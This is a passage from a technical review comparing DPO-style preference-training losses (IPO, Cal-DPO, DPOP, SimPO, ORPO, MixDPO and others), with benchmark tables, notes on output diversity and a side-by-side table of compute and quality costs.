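| SFT only | 76.97 | 71.96 | 84.80 |
| SFT, then IPO | 54.48 | 48.27 | 68.01 |
| SFT, then Cal-DPO | 66.80 | 65.76 | 82.90 |
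| SFT, then DPO | 70.24 | 64.44 | 83.27 |
| SFT, then DPOP | 72.43 | 69.07 | 84.91 |
| PVminerLLM2 | 81.40 | 75.46 | 85.54 |

All four earlier losses made the model worse at choosing codes than SFT alone. DPOP did the least harm, scoring 4.5 points below SFT, and SimPO failed to converge. IPO was better than DPO in Li's experiment but 16 points worse here. Cal-DPO was slightly better than DPO in Li's experiment and slightly worse here. DPOP was better than DPO in both experiments, though both used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

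PVminerLLM2 changes the DPO loss in three ways. It gives extra weight to the tokens in labels and supporting words and none to punctuation and other scaffolding. It also gives extra weight to messages with rare codes, and it adds a likelihood term that applies only to tokens in the preferred response to which the model assigns a low probability. When each change was added to DPO on its own, the likelihood term raised the code score from 70.24 to 77.88, the token weights raised it to 74.97, and the rare-code weights raised it to 72.43.

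The stated threshold for the likelihood term is 0.66, presumably a probability, but the formula compares it with a log-probability, which is never above zero. If the code follows the formula literally, the term applies to every token and is an ordinary likelihood term.

Fodeh and colleagues infer that falling likelihood was the main cause of failure, which is plausible, but they report no log-probabilities to confirm it. Adding only the likelihood term to the preference loss brought the score to within a point of SFT. The term may have undone DPO's damage, but training longer on the correct labels might have had the same effect, and they didn't test the term without the preference loss. They also compared losses only on their smallest model, where PVminerLLM2 improved the code score by 4.43 points over SFT. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the gain was 0.59 points.

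### Chat quality after tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most carefully tuned comparison, using about 650 GPU-days, compared with ten for Li's study. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on a chat dataset, then applied each loss to the resulting model using UltraFeedback. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates at each loss's best settings. The 95 per cent intervals for the preference-trained models are about ±1.5 to 2 points.

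| Training | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 |
| ORPO without its SFT term | 20.9 |
| IPO | 19.1 |
| DPO | 19.0 |
| APO-zero | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | 15.2 |

The losses that depend only on a difference between the two responses (SimPO, ORPO without its SFT term, IPO and DPO) all scored higher than the losses that give each response its own term. Two more losses of the second kind, not shown here, scored 15.1 and 13.5. If the eight losses were ranked at random, the first group would take the top four places 1 time in 70. The same split occurred on Mistral 7B. It did not occur with a 3B model on the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, where every loss in the table won between 90 and 93 per cent of comparisons.

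The separate terms in Cal-DPO and APO-zero help them resist a shared fall in both log-probabilities, but also seem to lower chat quality by 2 to 4 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that such losses keep training the model on pairs it already ranks correctly, which uses capacity that could go to harder pairs. They support this with toy experiments but present it as a hypothesis. It would also fit Razin and colleagues' view that displacement is often benign in ordinary chat.

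Including an SFT term in the loss lowered performance more. When training started from an SFT model, the alignment part of ORPO's loss alone reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, close to DPO's 23.4 per cent. Adding the SFT term back reduced the win rate to 13.4 per cent.

However, ORPO's SFT term is unusually heavy. At the chosen weights, it pushes the preferred response up about 1.3 times as hard as the preference part does in the two-outcome example. The averaged likelihood terms added to DPO are usually much lighter. The best weight on ORPO's preference part was also the largest tested, so a relatively lighter SFT term might have done better still. The result is a reason for caution about heavy SFT terms, but it doesn't show how much light ones reduce performance, if at all.

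ORPO can also sharply reduce a model's scores. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.33 across eight categories of chat task before preference training, 6.45 after DPO, 6.62 after SimPO and 2.12 after ORPO, but on SmolLM-3B, ORPO and DPO tied at 4.70. Llama's drop to a third of its original score looks more like the result of a badly chosen setting than a normal effect of ORPO.

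Pang and colleagues used SFT only where DPO is likely to do harm. Their method, MixDPO, trains with DPO on pairs whose quality ratings are far apart, then with SFT on the preferred responses of the 7,387 closest pairs, about 12 per cent of UltraFeedback. On Llama 3 8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.37 per cent under DPO to 14.42 per cent, and did better than dropping the closest pairs. But it scored about 4 points below DPO on Arena-Hard. The results also depend heavily on how many pairs go to SFT. When about half did, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell to 3.80 per cent, roughly the starting model's score.

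### Diversity

None of these comparisons measured how varied a model's answers remain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, but they compared training stages and data, not remedies. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

In the models trained to reason at length, SFT removed 62 per cent of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4 per cent. In the ordinary chat models, whose SFT data came from more sources, SFT removed 38 per cent and DPO another 23 per cent. DPO therefore appears to remove little diversity when SFT has already removed most of it. Both kinds of model ended with little more than a third of the original diversity.

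Win rates can be high despite this loss of diversity. On creative writing, the trained models beat the base model in over 97 per cent of comparisons, while the effective number of distinct stories among the 16 samples fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

An SFT term could reduce output diversity further or restore some of it, depending on the text it trains on. The chat models' SFT phase started from the reasoning model, whose outputs had already narrowed, and its broader data restored a median of 40 per cent of the lost diversity. An SFT term that trains on one preferred response per prompt lacks this breadth. Measuring diversity with and without the term would show whether this matters.

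### The costs side by side

SimPO saves memory because it needs no reference model, but engineers can get most of that saving with DPO by computing the reference log-probabilities once before training and then unloading the reference model. In Li's runs at 1.5B, SimPO took 14 minutes and DPO took 20. At 7B, SimPO took about 330 minutes and DPO took 360. IPO took 26 minutes at 1.5B although it needs almost the same computation as DPO, so small differences in these times don't reliably reflect differences in computation.

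The table compares each remedy with plain DPO. Differences on GSM8K come from Li, on code F1 from Fodeh and colleagues, and on Arena-Hard from Gorbatovski and colleagues, except for entries marked "own test", which come from the remedy's developers. Meng and colleagues measured SimPO's memory use, and the other memory entries are inferred from whether the method needs a reference model. The quality column leaves out refusals, on which the CHES filter did better than an SFT term.

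| Remedy | Compute | Memory | Data lost | Added settings | Measured change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed likelihood term | Almost none | None | None | Weight | GSM8K +11.3, AlpacaEval 2 +0.2 to +2.1 (own tests); no controlled comparison found |
| DPOP | Almost none | None | None | λ | GSM8K +3.9 (not significant), F1 +2.2; Arena-Hard not found |
| Cal-DPO | Almost none | None | None | None, but β needs retuning | GSM8K +2.4 (not significant), F1 −3.4, Arena-Hard −3.8 |
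| APO-zero | Almost none | None | None | Choice of version | Arena-Hard −1.7 |
| SFT on both responses first | Twice the SFT examples | None | None | Length of SFT | Won 52 to 69% of comparisons (own test) |
| MixDPO | Not found | None | Rejected responses in 12% of pairs | Threshold | AlpacaEval 2 +5, Arena-Hard about −4 (own test) |
| ORPO | Saves reference model | Saves reference model | None | λ | GSM8K +4.1 (not significant); Arena-Hard +1.9 without SFT term, −9.8 with it |
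| CPO | Saves reference model | Saves reference model | None | λ | GSM8K +1.7 (not significant); Arena-Hard not found |
| CHES filter | One pass over the data | None | 85 to 95% in safety tests | Share kept | General quality not found |
| ComPO | Many trials per update; total not found | Not found | None | Several | Higher win rates (own test) |
| IPO | Almost none | None | None | None (τ replaces β) | GSM8K +2.6 (not significant), F1 −15.8, Arena-Hard +0.1 |
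| SimPO | About 20% less time | About 10% less | None | γ | GSM8K −11.5 at 1.5B and +2.0 at 7B, Arena-Hard +2.5 |
| DPO-Shift | Almost none | None | None | f | Level on MT-Bench with f near 1, lower with small f (own test) |
| Gate-DPO | Almost none | None | None | Threshold and steepness | Won 52 to 69% on 30 prompts (own test); benchmarks not found |
| Reward calibration | About 4% more time | Not found | None | Smoothing | +0.5 on six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B (own test) |
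| C2-DPO | Almost none | None | None | λ | Higher MT-Bench scores (own test) |
| SquaredPO | Almost none | None | None | None | Level after one epoch, better after two or more (own test) |
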